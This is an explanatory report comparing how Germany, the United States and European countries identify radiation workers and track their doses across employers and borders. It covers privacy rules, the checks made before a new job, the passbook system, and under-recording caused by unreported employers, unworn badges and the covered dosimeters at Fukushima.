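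BfS worked out the procedure with the data protection commissioner, the federal office for IT security, two ministries and the dosimetry services. According to Frasch and to BfS's *The SSR Number*, it has these steps:

1. The employer sends BfS the worker's social security number, names, birth name, and date and place of birth through an encrypted web portal.
2. BfS turns the social security number into an SSR number with a two-stage cryptographic process, which it keeps separate from the registry.
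3. BfS deletes the social security number immediately and returns the SSR number to the employer.
4. The employer gives the SSR number to the dosimetry service, which sends it to the registry with the worker's doses.

The worker receives a certificate with the SSR number and must show it to later employers, according to *FAQ SSR-Nummer* (2019), a guide from the German dosimetry service MPA NRW. BfS's *Fachinformation zur Einführung von Personenkennzeichen im beruflichen Strahlenschutz* gives an example in which the invented social security number 65465424A012 becomes the SSR number DEA312345678.

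The same social security number always produces the same SSR number, so a worker who loses the certificate does not need a new number. MPA NRW's *Kurzanleitung Online Portal* explains that if a second employer applies for someone who already has a number, the dosimetry service's portal displays an error message but fills in the existing number. The application fails if the social security number, birth name and birth date don't match. A German social security number contains the holder's birth date and the first letter of the birth name, so this check can catch many typing errors before any dose is recorded under the wrong person.

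BfS says it deletes the social security number for data protection. Employers and dosimetry services routinely handle lists of workers and their doses. If those lists contained social security numbers, anyone who stole a list could look for the same people in pension or payroll records. An SSR number leads only to dose records, as long as nobody can recover the social security number from it.

A one-way mathematical function alone would not ensure that. Only a few billion social security numbers are possible for people of working age, so if the function were public, a computer could convert all of them within hours, and the thief could look up each SSR number in the results. To be irreversible in practice, the process must also depend on something BfS keeps secret, such as a cryptographic key.

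Foreign workers without a German social security number can use a national identity or social security number from their own country if it is theirs for their whole working life, as it is in most countries. But a Polish welder who starts with a Polish number and later receives a German one could end up with two SSR numbers, unless someone notices that the names and birth details match. People with no suitable number can get an SSR number based on personal details alone, which brings back the risks of matching by name.

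The larger gap is in the older records. BfS can match doses from before the change to a person only by the personal details that came with them, and it lists shared names, marriages and typing errors as causes of wrong assignments. A worker who started in 1995 has 24 years of such doses. BfS found nobody above the 400 mSv career limit in 2023. It could in principle have missed someone whose older doses are split between records, but there are unlikely to be many such cases. Even among workers exposed to radon, the group with the highest average dose, the mean in 2023 was 2.5 mSv, which would add up to only 100 mSv in forty years.

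A worker can also end up with two paper records. Germany requires people who work in other companies' radiation areas to carry a radiation passbook, a personal document with their dose history. In 2023, BfS dealt with 30 authorities that register these passbooks. BfS checks whether anyone holds two valid passbooks and, if so, notifies the authority concerned.

None of these numbers works automatically across a border. Eighteen of the 24 countries in HERCA's survey use the passbook to track their workers abroad. One of the 18 requires the employer to report the foreign dose to the national registry, where staff enter it by hand. Some authorities wanted registries to exchange data directly, but they would first have to agree on how to identify people. Germany's one-way number could make the exchange harder in one direction. If another country sends a worker's national number, BfS can derive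 the SSR number from it again and find the doses. But if BfS has deleted the foreign number, as it does with German ones, it cannot use that number to send doses back without a request.

### Who may see a history

A dose history can also show where someone worked, when, and for whom. Workers can lose a job because of a high total, so for many of them privacy is partly about staying employable. In Germany a plant may refuse a worker entry because of an earlier dose in the passbook, and Ko and colleagues suggest that interventional radiologists may fear being excluded from procedures if they exceed a limit.

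In Canada, workers can see and download their dose history through an online portal, and Health Canada tells employers to get it from them. During the transition, it still accepts requests from employers in exceptional cases. Under this arrangement, an employer cannot look up a worker's history without the worker knowing. But a worker who wants the job can hardly refuse to share it, and the employer has to trust that nobody has altered the downloaded copy.

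In the United States an employer can get a worker's dose history directly, with the worker's signature. Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), the contractor that runs REIRS for the NRC, describes the procedure in *How to Submit a Dose History Request*. An organisation may ask about up to ten people at a time and must send a signed release for each. Individuals who want their own records send a release with a photo ID. ORAU's staff search REIRS and the Department of Energy's separate registry, which covers workers at that department's sites, and email the result as an encrypted file. Outsiders cannot search the database, and its server is not connected to the internet.

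The NRC's *Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS) Records*, a notice that the US Privacy Act requires, lists the cases in which the agency may disclose records without the worker's consent if disclosure is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. One case is when a federal, state, local or foreign agency needs a record to decide whether to hire or retain an employee or issue a security clearance. So a private contractor needs the worker's signature, but a government agency deciding whether to hire the same person might not need it. The NRC may also return data to the licensee that supplied it. The records are permanent, and the National Archives receives an updated copy every five years.

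Under German law, BfS may give information to authorities, accident insurers and the people legally responsible for radiation protection at a workplace, but only as far as they need it for their duties. Researchers receive anonymised data. Workers can ask for everything the registry holds about them. The environment ministry's description of this service, BMUV (2024), cites the Radiation Protection Act and Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right of access to their personal data.

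The Radiation Protection Act requires BfS to record the doses, so under the GDPR the registry does not need a worker's consent, and a worker cannot opt out to hide a high total. Since November 2024, requests for access have generally cost at least €91, or about €307 if BfS has to query the database and check the result for plausibility, according to Examion, a company that sells X-ray equipment. Workers, authorities and accident insurers pay nothing, so employers have a reason to let workers make the request.

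Privacy rules can also keep out people who would use the data to protect workers. In HERCA's survey, three countries said one challenge of running a registry was opening or improving access for radiation protection experts, occupational doctors and workers.

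## Checking a worker's past dose before the next job

Licensees report to the American registry, REIRS, only once a year. When a plant wants to hire a contractor in October, REIRS may therefore have none of the doses that count towards the current limit, even if its records for earlier years are complete and correctly linked. The new employer has to collect those doses from the worker and from earlier employers. European countries mostly rely on the radiation passbook, which the worker brings to each site.

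### The American check, step by step

The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of prior occupational dose*. They cover workers whose dose a licensee has to monitor, which for most adults means anyone likely to receive more than 5 mSv in a year. The licensee must establish what each of them has already received in the current year. It may rely on any of the following:

- a written statement of this year's doses, signed by the worker or by the most recent employer for whom the worker did radiation work
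- an up-to-date Form 4, the worker's cumulative history, signed by the worker and countersigned by the most recent or current employer
- a report from that employer by telephone, telegram, electronic media or letter (if the licensee cannot tell whether the report is authentic, it must ask for written confirmation)

A record of past dose therefore needs only the worker's signature. The licensee then lists every period of exposure on a Form 4, with the dose from each report and a note wherever no report was available, and the worker signs it. The licensee keeps the form until the NRC ends its licence, and the supporting papers for three years.

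Each new employer gets its evidence from the most recent one, so a worker's dose history passes from employer to employer. Suppose the contractor from the earlier example received 12 mSv at each of plants A, B and C, and now arrives at plant D. If every plant did its check, C's Form 4 lists the doses from A and B as well as its own, and D gets all 36 mSv from one document. If B could not obtain A's record, D also gets B's note about the gap and knows what to ask for. But if the contractor never mentioned A to B, the form has neither a dose nor a note for A, and C and D receive a history that looks complete. REIRS could reveal the omission only after the following April, when all four plants have reported.

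Once the licensee knows the earlier doses, it subtracts them from the annual limit. When the current rules came in, the NRC gave the example of a worker who had received 1.5 rem (15 mSv) by the end of June 1992 and had 3.5 rem left for the rest of the year. Licensees did not have to spread this allowance over the remaining months.

A worker who has reached the limit can receive no more dose that year outside a planned special exposure. A questioner in the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* suggested allowing another 1 mSv, arguing that a small extra dose is not biologically significant. The NRC refused, and it had already removed an allowance of 1 rem a quarter after an overexposure when it completed the 1991 rule. A contractor who depends on outage work and reaches 50 mSv in May therefore goes seven months without radiation work.

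A worker leaving a job can request a written report of the current year's dose. The NRC noted in *Occupational Dose Records, Labeling Containers, and the Total Effective Dose Equivalent* (2007), which revised its record-keeping rules, that workers already had this option. It was replying to a commenter who wanted employers to report doses at the end of a job so that people could inform their next employer. The report covers only the dose from one licensee's operations, so someone who has worked at four outages needs four reports, or a Form 4 that combines them. Under the same revision, workers who receive 1 mSv or less, about 80 percent of those monitored, no longer get an annual report unless they ask for one.

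### Why lifetime records matter only for planned special exposures

Until the 1991 rule, American regulations also capped a worker's lifetime dose at 5(N − 18) rem, where N is the worker's age. A 30-year-old could have accumulated at most 5 × 12 = 60 rem (600 mSv), and an employer needed the worker's full dose history to check this. The 1991 rule dropped the formula, and since then no ordinary American limit has depended on doses from earlier years.

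Licensees nevertheless had to keep trying to obtain lifetime records, partly because federal guidance recommended that workers have them. In an answer from that period, the NRC allowed licensees that planned no special exposures to collect only the effective dose for earlier years, without the separate figures for skin and eyes. The licensee that asked had noted that some companies voluntarily used past doses to keep workers within the ICRP's recommended average. In 2007 the NRC ended the requirement to seek lifetime records. It argued that the records had no regulatory use outside planned special exposures, so the change would reduce paperwork without reducing protection.

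A planned special exposure still requires a lifetime check because such exposures have a lifetime cap of 250 mSv. The cap covers only doses from earlier planned special exposures and doses above the limits, including those from accidents. A worker who had received 40 mSv a year for twenty years, or 800 mSv, would have used none of it, because each year's dose was within the limit. In Germany, that worker would have reached the career limit of 400 mSv after ten years. An American plant that follows the rules exactly may never learn that a new contractor has such a history.

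The NRC's 2026 proposal would make some earlier years matter again, because its planned dose limit extension depends on a five-year total. A worker with incomplete records for those years could not take part. For an extension in September 2027, the plant could get the 2023 to 2026 doses from REIRS if the worker's employers were licensees of the types that report to it, but the plant would need to get the 2027 doses from the employers. For an extension in February 2027, the plant might also have to ask them for the 2026 doses.

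The proposal appeared on 15 July 2026, with comments due by 31 August (National Law Review, 2026). In a letter of 27 August, the NRC (2026) refused a request from a co-chair of the Congressional Labor Caucus for more time to comment. The last date in the NRC's schedule for the rule is 23 November 2026.

### When the records do not arrive

Employers close, lose files or answer slowly. If a licensee cannot complete the record for the current year, it must lower the worker's allowance by 1.25 rem (12.5 mSv) for each quarter with missing records in which the worker did something that could have involved exposure. In mSv, the allowance is

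allowance = 50 − known doses − 12.5 × (number of missing quarters)

The NRC explained the rule in the Federal Register (1991), the US government's official journal, with the example of an experienced worker who joins a company on 1 July without records. Two quarters are missing, so the company may allow the worker 50 − 2 × 12.5 = 25 mSv (2.5 rem) until the records arrive. The eyes and skin have their own annual limits, and the company also deducts a quarter of each limit for every missing quarter.

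Under the earlier rules, a licensee without records had to assume that the worker had received the full limit. Commenters objected to recording such "fictitious" doses, partly because they would distort health research. If a group of workers had each received 10 mSv but their records showed 50, researchers would estimate the cancer risk per millisievert at a fifth of its true value. The NRC agreed. Licensees now apply the deduction when they plan a worker's dose, but they leave the assumed figure out of the permanent record and note that the data are missing.

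The deduction keeps a worker within the annual limit if their earlier dose came to 12.5 mSv a quarter or less, but it may have been higher. A worker might receive 45 mSv (4.5 rem) by the end of March and join a new plant on 1 April without records. The new plant would deduct 12.5 mSv for the missing quarter and could allow another 37.5 mSv. The worker could then end the year with 82.5 mSv (8.25 rem), even though the new plant followed the deduction rule. By the NRC's figure for cancer risk, the 32.5 mSv above the limit would add about 0.16 percentage points to the worker's lifetime risk of a fatal cancer.

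| Worker joins without records on | Deduction | New plant may allow | Year's total if the worker had already received 36 mSv | Year's total if the worker had already received 45 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 12.5 mSv | 37.5 mSv | 73.5 mSv | 82.5 mSv |
| 1 July | 25 mSv | 25 mSv | 61 mSv | 70 mSv |
| 1 October | 37.5 mSv | 12.5 mSv | 48.5 mSv | 57.5 mSv |

The rule protects the contractor who receives 36 mSv from three outages spread over nine months, since even the full allowance at the fourth plant brings the year's total to only 48.5 mSv. It fails when the dose comes quickly, as it often does in outage work. In the worst case, if a worker changed plants every quarter and no records ever followed, the four plants could allow 50, 37.5, 25 and 12.5 mSv, or 125 mSv in total. That is very unlikely, because the worker would have to receive the whole allowance at each plant. The 82.5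 mSv case requires only one missing record and two plants with a lot of high-dose work.

No quarterly limit now prevents a worker from receiving 4.5 rem by March at one plant. The occupational limits in the Code of Federal Regulations are annual, and shorter periods apply only in special cases, such as a weekly cap on soluble uranium, which is chemically toxic, and a duty to avoid large month-to-month variation for pregnant workers. Before the 1991 rule, the ordinary limit was 1.25 rem a quarter, or 3 rem under certain conditions, so 4.5 rem by March would have been a breach at the first plant. The deduction of 1.25 rem matches the old ordinary limit and made sense as an upper estimate while that limit applied, but a worker can now lawfully receive four times as much in a quarter.

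In 1991, one commenter asked for a quarterly limit of 0.5 rem (5 mSv) for workers whose records had not arrived. The worker with 45 mSv would then have reached exactly 50 mSv at the end of June, and the records might have arrived by then. The NRC answered that someone with all four quarters missing could not receive more than a member of the public anyway. That is true, but it doesn't help a worker who arrives in April with one quarter missing and most of the year's limit already used.

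The flat deduction also gives workers the wrong incentives. The worker with 45 mSv has 5 mSv left if the records arrive and 37.5 mSv if they don't. Someone who received only 2 mSv before April has 48 mSv left with records and 37.5 mSv without. Missing records therefore give the most extra work to the people with the highest doses, while workers with low doses have the most reason to chase theirs. A worker who hides an earlier job does better still, because the plant then has no reason to deduct anything.

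The 2026 proposal would leave the deduction unchanged but change when licensees must report an excess dose. They must now report any dose above the annual limit to the NRC. Under the proposal, they would have to report an unplanned excess in effective dose only if the worker's total for the current year and the previous four exceeded 250 mSv. The worker with 82.5 mSv would exceed that total only after averaging more than about 42 mSv a year over the previous four years. Licensees would therefore no longer report most failures of the deduction as excess doses, which would make it harder to tell how often the deduction fails.

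### The passbook in Europe

European regulators took up the problem in the early 1980s, when contractors were receiving 80 percent or more of the total dose at most nuclear facilities. According to Fremout, Amor Calvo and colleagues, in *Ongoing efforts of HERCA on the Harmonisation of the Radiological Monitoring Systems*, contractors' individual doses were also usually higher than those of permanent staff, yet the European safety standards of 1980 did not explicitly cover them. A 1990 directive set out to give contractors the same protection as permanent staff. It required each country to set up a central network or issue a personal monitoring document to every itinerant worker in category A, the higher-dose group. Until Europe had a uniform system, category A workers who crossed borders needed the document even if their country had a network. The 2013 directive on radiation protection replaced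 the 1990 one. Its Article 51 covers itinerant workers, and its Annex X lists the data to exchange about them.

With a passbook, staff at the site check a worker's past dose when he arrives. Suppose a Madrid firm sends a welder to a Belgian reactor for a job that should give him about 6 mSv. The firm has already obtained the passbook, arranged his badge, medical examinations and basic training, and entered his doses for the year so far, 11 mSv. Before he enters the controlled area, staff at the Belgian plant read the passbook to check whether the job will keep him within the limit, whether he is medically fit, and whether he needs training for that site. When he leaves, they write in the plant's own estimate of his dose, say 6.4 mSv. If he goes to a French plant the following week, its staff can see that he has received 17.4 mSv and has 2.6 left under the ordinary limit of 20.

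The estimate covers the weeks before the official result arrives. His badge may still be at the laboratory when he reaches the French plant, and his employer will enter the dose of record later. American rules also let plants pass on a figure by telephone or electronically, but the next plant has to ask for it.

HERCA drew up a model passbook after surveying 23 countries in 2008. The model distinguishes mandatory from optional fields, and countries may use their own design if it contains the mandatory data. The European Commission used the mandatory fields in drafting the new directive. Fremout and colleagues, who worked on the model, also describe good practice for issuing passbooks. Each worker should have only one passbook, even with several employers, so it needs room for more than one employer's name. The issuing body should keep a register that links each serial number to one uniquely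 identified worker and records the expiry date and whether the passbook has been returned. Employers and sites should each list the people allowed to write in it.

American commenters had proposed something similar, a "traveling dose history", before the 1991 rule. In the Federal Register, the NRC acknowledged that a passport with dose and security data had worked in Japan and elsewhere. But the agency can regulate only its licensees, not individual workers, so it required the licensees to keep and send the records.

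By 2021, 21 of the 24 countries that answered HERCA's survey used a passbook, and one more was preparing to. Fifteen still issued it on paper. Nine countries could not say how many itinerant workers they had or how many companies employed them, and in the others the number of workers ranged from 47 to 50,942. Some passbooks had not been returned for more than ten years, and workers had reported losing others. Countries also disagreed about whether category B workers should have a passbook.

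Fremout and colleagues had pointed out the passbook's main weaknesses about a decade earlier. It copies data that dosimetry services and authorities already hold in fragments, and each extra copy allows errors and misuse. A worker with jobs in two countries, or with two employers, might receive two passbooks. The full history stays in the registry of the country where the employer is based. If the worker later starts working elsewhere, nobody guarantees that the history will follow, even though the EU's five-year average depends on doses from before the move.

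The working group considered three remedies. An electronic network linking all the data would solve most of these problems, but it would be expensive and raise privacy and security questions. A magnetic card would be neater than the existing passbook but have much the same faults. The cheapest option, a shared database of issued passbooks, would prevent anyone from holding two but do nothing about lost passbooks or wrong entries. HERCA's board had ordered a feasibility study of electronic exchange in December 2010. In the 2021 survey, half of the comments on passbooks were still requests for an electronic one, and some respondents wanted a common version for all of Europe.

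A country can remove part of the difficulty on its own by having the same body issue passbooks and keep dose records. In the Netherlands, according to de With's *Dose Registration System in The Netherlands and Europe*, the national registry issues the passbooks and exchanges data on itinerant workers, following HERCA's principles. The registry already has each worker's identity number and dose history, so it can look up both when someone applies for a passbook, although it still depends on other countries for doses received abroad.

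### Two employers at the same time

A check before the job works best when a worker finishes one job before starting the next, because the earlier dose is then final, apart from corrections. If a worker has two employers at once, the dose history goes out of date every working day, so the total one employer checks in the morning may be wrong by evening.

Suppose a cardiologist works three days a week at a hospital and two at a clinic, in one of the European countries that limit the dose to the lens of the eye to 20 mSv a year. Seven countries told HERCA that they had lowered their limit to this level. On 1 July the hospital has recorded 7 mSv to the lens and the clinic 5. The two exchange figures, and each calculates that the cardiologist has 20 − 12 = 8 mSv left. If the cardiologist then receives 8 mSv at each workplace, the total for the year will be 28 mSv, which is over the limit even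 though both calculations were correct on 1 July.

In 1991 the NRC suggested that two employers who know about each other should agree in advance to each use less than half of the limit. They could also divide it unequally, so the hospital and the clinic might split the 20 mSv by working days, with 12 for the hospital and 8 for the clinic.

| Arrangement | What the employers must exchange | Highest possible total |
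|---|---|---|
| Each checks the other's figure once, on 1 July | One figure each | 28 mSv |
| They divide the limit 12 to 8 in January | Nothing after January | 20 mSv |
| They share doses every day | A figure each working day | 20 mSv, plus at most one day's dose |

Dividing the limit is safe and takes little effort, but it can waste some of the allowance. If the clinic closes its X-ray room in July, after giving 5 of its 8 mSv, the hospital must still stop at 12. The cardiologist then has to stop doing procedures at a total of 17 mSv, with 3 mSv unused. The employers can avoid this by dividing the limit again later, as long as the clinic gives up its unused share before the hospital starts to use it.

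Sharing doses keeps the whole limit available, but the figures are always slightly old. The dose that an employer doesn't know about is roughly the weekly dose at the other job multiplied by the delay in weeks. If the cardiologist receives 0.2 mSv a week at the clinic, wearing a badge for three months and then sending it to the laboratory for a month can leave about 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 mSv unreported. Weekly electronic reports, which French nuclear sites already send to the national registry, would reduce that to 0.2 mSv. This is harder for medical staff because many X-ray machines produce radiation in pulses, and one authority told HERCA that approved electronic dosimeters have limitations in pulsed radiation. Hospitals will often find it more practical to divide the limit.

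Neither method works if an employer does not know about the other job. An American radiographer who passes the check in January may start weekend shifts with a second firm in May. The second firm must establish the dose received at the first, but the rule doesn't require it to inform the first firm. The first firm must still reduce the radiographer's allowance by any dose received elsewhere, which it can do only if the radiographer or the second firm tells it. Regulators can also lack this information. Finland's authority told HERCA that it does not know the doses of Finnish aircrew who fly for foreign airlines.

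## Missing employers, unworn badges and hidden doses

A new employer can find out about a worker's past dose only if somebody measured and recorded it. Often nobody did, or the record is kept where neither the new employer nor the national registry has access to it. Sometimes the registry has a figure, but it is wrong.

### Employers that do not report

The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, published in March 2026, reports that 22,509 people were each monitored by two or more licensees during 2024. The agency added up each person's doses in REIRS and found nobody above 50 mSv. The highest total was 44.5 mSv.

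But the NRC can add up only the doses it receives. Most states have agreements with the NRC under which they license most users of radioactive material. These "Agreement States" regulate more than eight times as many facilities as the NRC in industrial radiography, the manufacture of radioactive products and waste disposal. They don't have to make their licensees report to REIRS. Some licensees send their doses anyway, but the NRC leaves those out of its analysis. Power reactors and fuel factories must report in every state, so the records of outage work are close to complete.

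The count also leaves out doses from Department of Energy sites. The NRC's contractor consults the department's registry when an employer requests a worker's history, but the NRC's annual search for people over the limit covers only REIRS.

The missing states matter most for industrial radiographers. The 51 radiography firms that reported for 2024 monitored 3,158 people, and those with a measurable dose received 5 mSv on average. The average at power reactors was 1.4 mSv, even after the NRC added up itinerant workers' doses. Licensees of all types sent in 25 individual records of 30 mSv or more, all for radiographers, two of whom had also worked for another licensee that year. If the eight-to-one ratio holds for radiography alone, more than 400 other firms don't have to report to REIRS.

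Suppose a radiographer receives 30 mSv at a Texas firm between January and June, then moves to a firm in a state where the NRC issues the licences and receives another 28 mSv by December. The total of 58 mSv is 8 mSv over the annual limit of 50 mSv. Texas licenses its own radiography firms, so REIRS gets only the 28 mSv. If the second firm had known about the first job, it would have capped the radiographer's dose there at 20 mSv. If the radiographer says nothing, the breach may never be discovered. By contrast, an outage contractor's hidden job would eventually show up in REIRS.

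Documented cases of people exceeding the limit through two employers are hard to find. Between 2014 and 2024, seven people in REIRS had an annual total above 50 mSv, but the NRC doesn't say how many employers each of them had. The lack of cases is reassuring for reactor workers, because REIRS covers every plant and no itinerant plant worker reached 30 mSv in 2024. It is much less reassuring for radiographers, because REIRS never receives most of the dose records that would reveal a breach.

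*Individual Monitoring and Occupational Dose Record Management in China* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2016) reports that China had about 350,000 radiation workers and that about 90 percent had individual monitoring, which leaves some 35,000 without a badge. Nuclear power plants monitored everyone, and coverage was generally higher in the east of the country than in the west. The national registry, which opened in 2009, had records from 35,000 employers by 2014, about half of those using radiation. Small employers often change their names, and the registry then lists one employer as several.

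### Hospital staff who fall between records

Several countries built their registries around nuclear plants, and Japan's leaves out ordinary hospital staff. South Korea has a separate registry for staff who work with diagnostic X-rays, so one person's doses can be split between two registries. The X-ray registry held dose records for 97,801 people in 2020, including doctors, technologists, dentists, dental hygienists, nurses and medical assistants.

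Britain's resident doctors (doctors in training) rotate between hospitals run by different National Health Service organisations, called Trusts. Many use X-ray imaging to set broken bones, and each Trust decides for itself whether they need a badge. British rules let an employer do without badges if it assesses the expected dose to be below 1 mSv a year. If a doctor works at three Trusts in a year, each Trust could correctly expect to give a dose below 1 mSv while the doctor's total for the year exceeds it.

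For *A survey of UK standards of radiation protection amongst orthopaedic surgeons* (2025), Ninkovic-Hall, Chapman and colleagues asked surgeons about this through social media and regional training groups. In total, 28 consultants (senior specialists) and 79 resident doctors responded.

| | Consultants | Resident doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Have a dosimeter | 32% | 6% |
| No dedicated dosimeter when working at remote sites | 40% | 57% |
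| Have received feedback on their dose | 20% | 3% |
| No confidence in their employer's monitoring | 67% | 77% |
| Want a national registry of annual doses | 63% | 80% |
| Want a national record of lifetime dose | 63% | 83% |

The percentages are based on very few people. Six percent of 79 is about five doctors, and the consultants who replied make up 0.4 percent of the UK total. Surgeons who worry about radiation were probably also more likely to answer. So the survey can't be used to estimate how many British surgeons lack a badge, but it does show that some who regularly work with X-rays have none. Typical doses in the specialty are 0.5 to 3.5 mSv a year, so few of these surgeons are likely to be near a limit. They are more likely to lack a complete record of their career dose, because the UK has no standard method for adding up the doses of staff who move between Trusts. Ninkovic-Hall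 and colleagues suggest giving each rotating doctor one personal dosimeter to take from job to job, which would produce a single record.

Some US hospitals don't request dose reports for employees who also work elsewhere. *Monitoring the Occupational Radiation Exposure of an Individual at Multiple Institutions* (Frye, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 300 radiation safety officers, the people who run radiation protection at a workplace. Fifty replied, and 36 answered the main question, whether they request these reports. Of those 36, 26 (72 percent) said they do. Among the 16 officers with more than ten years' experience, 14 did. Only one in six officers returned the questionnaire, and the more conscientious ones were probably more likely to respond, so the true share of hospitals that request the reports may well be lower than 72 percent.

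Frye and colleagues concluded that American rules don't make clear who should add up the doses of a person with several employers. That is fair for someone who holds two jobs at the same time, but when someone changes jobs, the new employer must add up the doses.

Hospital staff also fall under two agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates X-ray machines at most private employers, while the NRC or the state regulates radioactive material. OSHA's whole-body limit is 12.5 mSv a quarter, and the NRC's is 50 mSv a year. A technologist who receives 15 mSv in one quarter from X-ray machines has exceeded OSHA's limit, but the same dose from radioactive drugs would be lawful. A badge reading doesn't show which source the dose came from. Frye and colleagues think the NRC's annual limit applies to people who work with both, and propose a central registry that every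 employer would report to.

A registry can hold a worker's complete badge record and still miss the dose to the part of the body that receives the most radiation. Nuclear medicine staff draw radioactive drugs into syringes, so their fingers can receive a far higher dose than their chest, where they wear the badge. European law limits the dose to the skin to 500 mSv a year, measured over the most exposed square centimetre. Kyriakidou, Schlief and colleagues, in *Need for harmonization of extremity dose monitoring in nuclear medicine*, wrote to the authorities in 25 European countries in 2019 and 2020, and 16 answered. Croatia, France and the Netherlands did not include hand doses in their national registries, though France's now does. Poland registered them only for category A workers. Ukraine kept all its doses in local databases. In 12 of the 16 countries, no more than half of the nuclear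 medicine staff wore a dosimeter on the finger or wrist.

Even a ring dosimeter gives too low a figure, because it sits at the base of the finger and the fingertip is closer to the syringe. A European measurement campaign recommended multiplying the ring's reading by 6. On that basis, the fingertip passes 500 mSv once the ring shows more than

500 / 6 ≈ 83 mSv

Across the 14 countries that supplied figures, six workers had a reading above 500 mSv, 125 above 150 mSv and 1,155 above 50 mSv. If the factor of 6 is right for all of them, between 125 and 1,155 workers had fingertip doses above the limit. Other studies have found factors as low as 2, which would put the number between 6 and 125. The true number may also be higher, because many of the readings came from wrist dosimeters, which can understate the fingertip dose by a factor of about 20. Kyriakidou and colleagues add that nobody knows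 whether the most exposed staff wear their rings all year.

### Badges that stay in the drawer

Two studies in South Korea tried to measure how much dose the registry misses when medical staff don't wear their badges. Both covered staff involved in interventional procedures, who must wear a badge on the left side of the chest, under the lead apron.

In the summer of 2017, Ko and colleagues gave their 56 radiologists, who came from 40 hospitals, a second badge to wear for one month. Korean laboratories commonly use this type of badge, and the radiologists wore it in the same position as their official one. The researchers chose a month in which each participant had no holiday and sent weekly text reminders. They multiplied the month's dose by three to estimate the quarterly dose, then compared the estimate with the quarterly dose in the registry. They also asked participants how often they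 usually wore the official badge.

| Official badge worn | Participants | Mean quarterly dose, study badge | Mean quarterly dose, registry | Share that reached the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the time | 37 | 0.95 mSv | 0.69 mSv | 73% |
| Less than 75% of the time | 19 | 2.52 mSv | 0.13 mSv | 5% |
| All | 56 | 1.48 mSv | 0.50 mSv | 34% |

Among the regular wearers, the difference between the two badges was small enough to be due to chance. Among the others, the registry recorded about a twentieth of the dose measured by the study badge. Ranking the two groups by registry dose would put them in the wrong order, because the radiologists with the lower recorded doses received higher real doses on average. Across all 56 radiologists, the registry dose and the study badge dose were almost uncorrelated (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

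The main weakness is that the researchers multiplied one month's dose by three to estimate a quarterly dose. A radiologist with an unusually busy month would appear to have a high quarterly dose, and the researchers had picked months without holidays. That could explain part of the gap among regular wearers, but it cannot explain a gap of almost twenty to one in the other group. The highest estimate for any participant was 15 mSv in a quarter, and at that rate a person would pass 50 mSv before the end of the year.

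The second study, *Underestimation of Radiation Doses by Compliance of Wearing Dosimeters* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2022), covered many more people but relied on self-reported badge use. It surveyed 989 doctors, nurses and technologists online and linked their answers to the registry. Only 53 percent said they always wore their badge, and 17 percent said they wore it less than a quarter of the time. The researchers left the registry dose unchanged for people who always wore the badge and multiplied it by 1.15 for those who wore it 75 to 99 percent of the time, by 2 for 25 to 74 percent, and by 8 for less than 25 percent. This correction raised the average annual dose from 0.95 to 1.79 mSv, an increase of 89 percent.

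About 86 percent of that increase comes from the 165 people in the lowest group, whose average dose rose from 0.62 to 4.97 mSv after correction. The factor of 8 applied to them assumes that they wore the badge about an eighth of the time, the middle of the range from 0 to 25 percent. If they had worn it a quarter of the time, the factor would be 4, and the average for all 989 people would rise by about 45 percent instead of 89. If some of them never wore it, no factor would recover their dose. The method also assumes that people receive radiation at the same rate with and without the badge, which would be wrong if they wore it only for long procedures.

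Both studies find that the registry under-records dose, and by roughly similar amounts. It probably holds between a third and two-thirds of the dose that these groups receive. This estimate does not apply to outage contractors, who work in controlled areas where staff check for a dosimeter at the entrance, or to hospital workers whose doses are close to zero anyway.

People leave their badges off for ordinary reasons as well as calculated ones. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, doctors were more likely than other staff to wear the badge irregularly. So were people who seldom did X-ray procedures and those who didn't always wear a lead apron, which suggests that some staff pay less attention to radiation. The researchers also mention discomfort during work and fear of trouble with the regulator. Earlier surveys elsewhere found that 15 percent of orthopaedic surgeons in Ireland wore a badge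 regularly, compared with 84 percent of general surgeons in the United States and 93.5 percent of radiologists in Jordan.

Registries are poorly suited to detecting any of this, because their alerts respond to high doses. A badge left in a drawer records a very low dose, so a radiologist who doesn't wear one can appear to have had almost no exposure. Ko and colleagues recommend that the authorities also inspect people whose doses repeatedly fall below the detectable minimum. An inspector could go further and compare each person's dose with the number of procedures they carried out, which hospitals already record for other purposes.

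### When a high reading costs someone the job

Workers close to a dose limit may lose work, so both they and an employer that has nobody to replace them can gain from a low reading.

The best-known case comes from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where contractors were cleaning up after the accident of March 2011. In July 2012 the national newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that an executive of the subcontractor Build-Up had told workers in December 2011 to put lead covers over their dosimeters. The newspaper cited the workers' recording of the conversation, in which he warned that they would otherwise reach their annual limit of 50 mSv and have to stop working. Some workers refused, but the company's president admitted that others had used the covers. The health ministry opened an investigation.

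A thin lead cover hides only part of the dose. Much of the radiation at the plant came from caesium, and it takes roughly 6.5 mm of lead to stop half of the gamma rays from caesium-137. A cover 3 mm thick would let through about

0.5^(3/6.5) ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. A worker whose covered dosimeter showed 50 mSv would have received about 69 mSv. Such a reading is hard to spot, because it is neither zero nor much lower than those of other people on the same job, especially if the whole crew has covers.

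The plant's operator, Tepco, later issued protective suits with a transparent chest panel so that others could see whether the dosimeter was covered. The panel helps only if someone from outside the subcontractor is looking, since in this case the subcontractor's own management gave the order to cover the dosimeters. Workers could also carry both a badge and an electronic dosimeter as a check. The two readings would disagree if only one device was covered, but not if both were.

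At Fukushima the employer decided to hide doses, whereas the Korean radiologists made their own decisions about wearing badges. A surgeon who leaves a badge in a drawer is usually acting alone, and better training or feedback might change the habit. A subcontractor's employee who refuses to cover a dosimeter risks losing the job, and one who agrees shares the employer's motive to keep quiet. At Fukushima, the workers' recording exposed the scheme.

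### Readings that are too high

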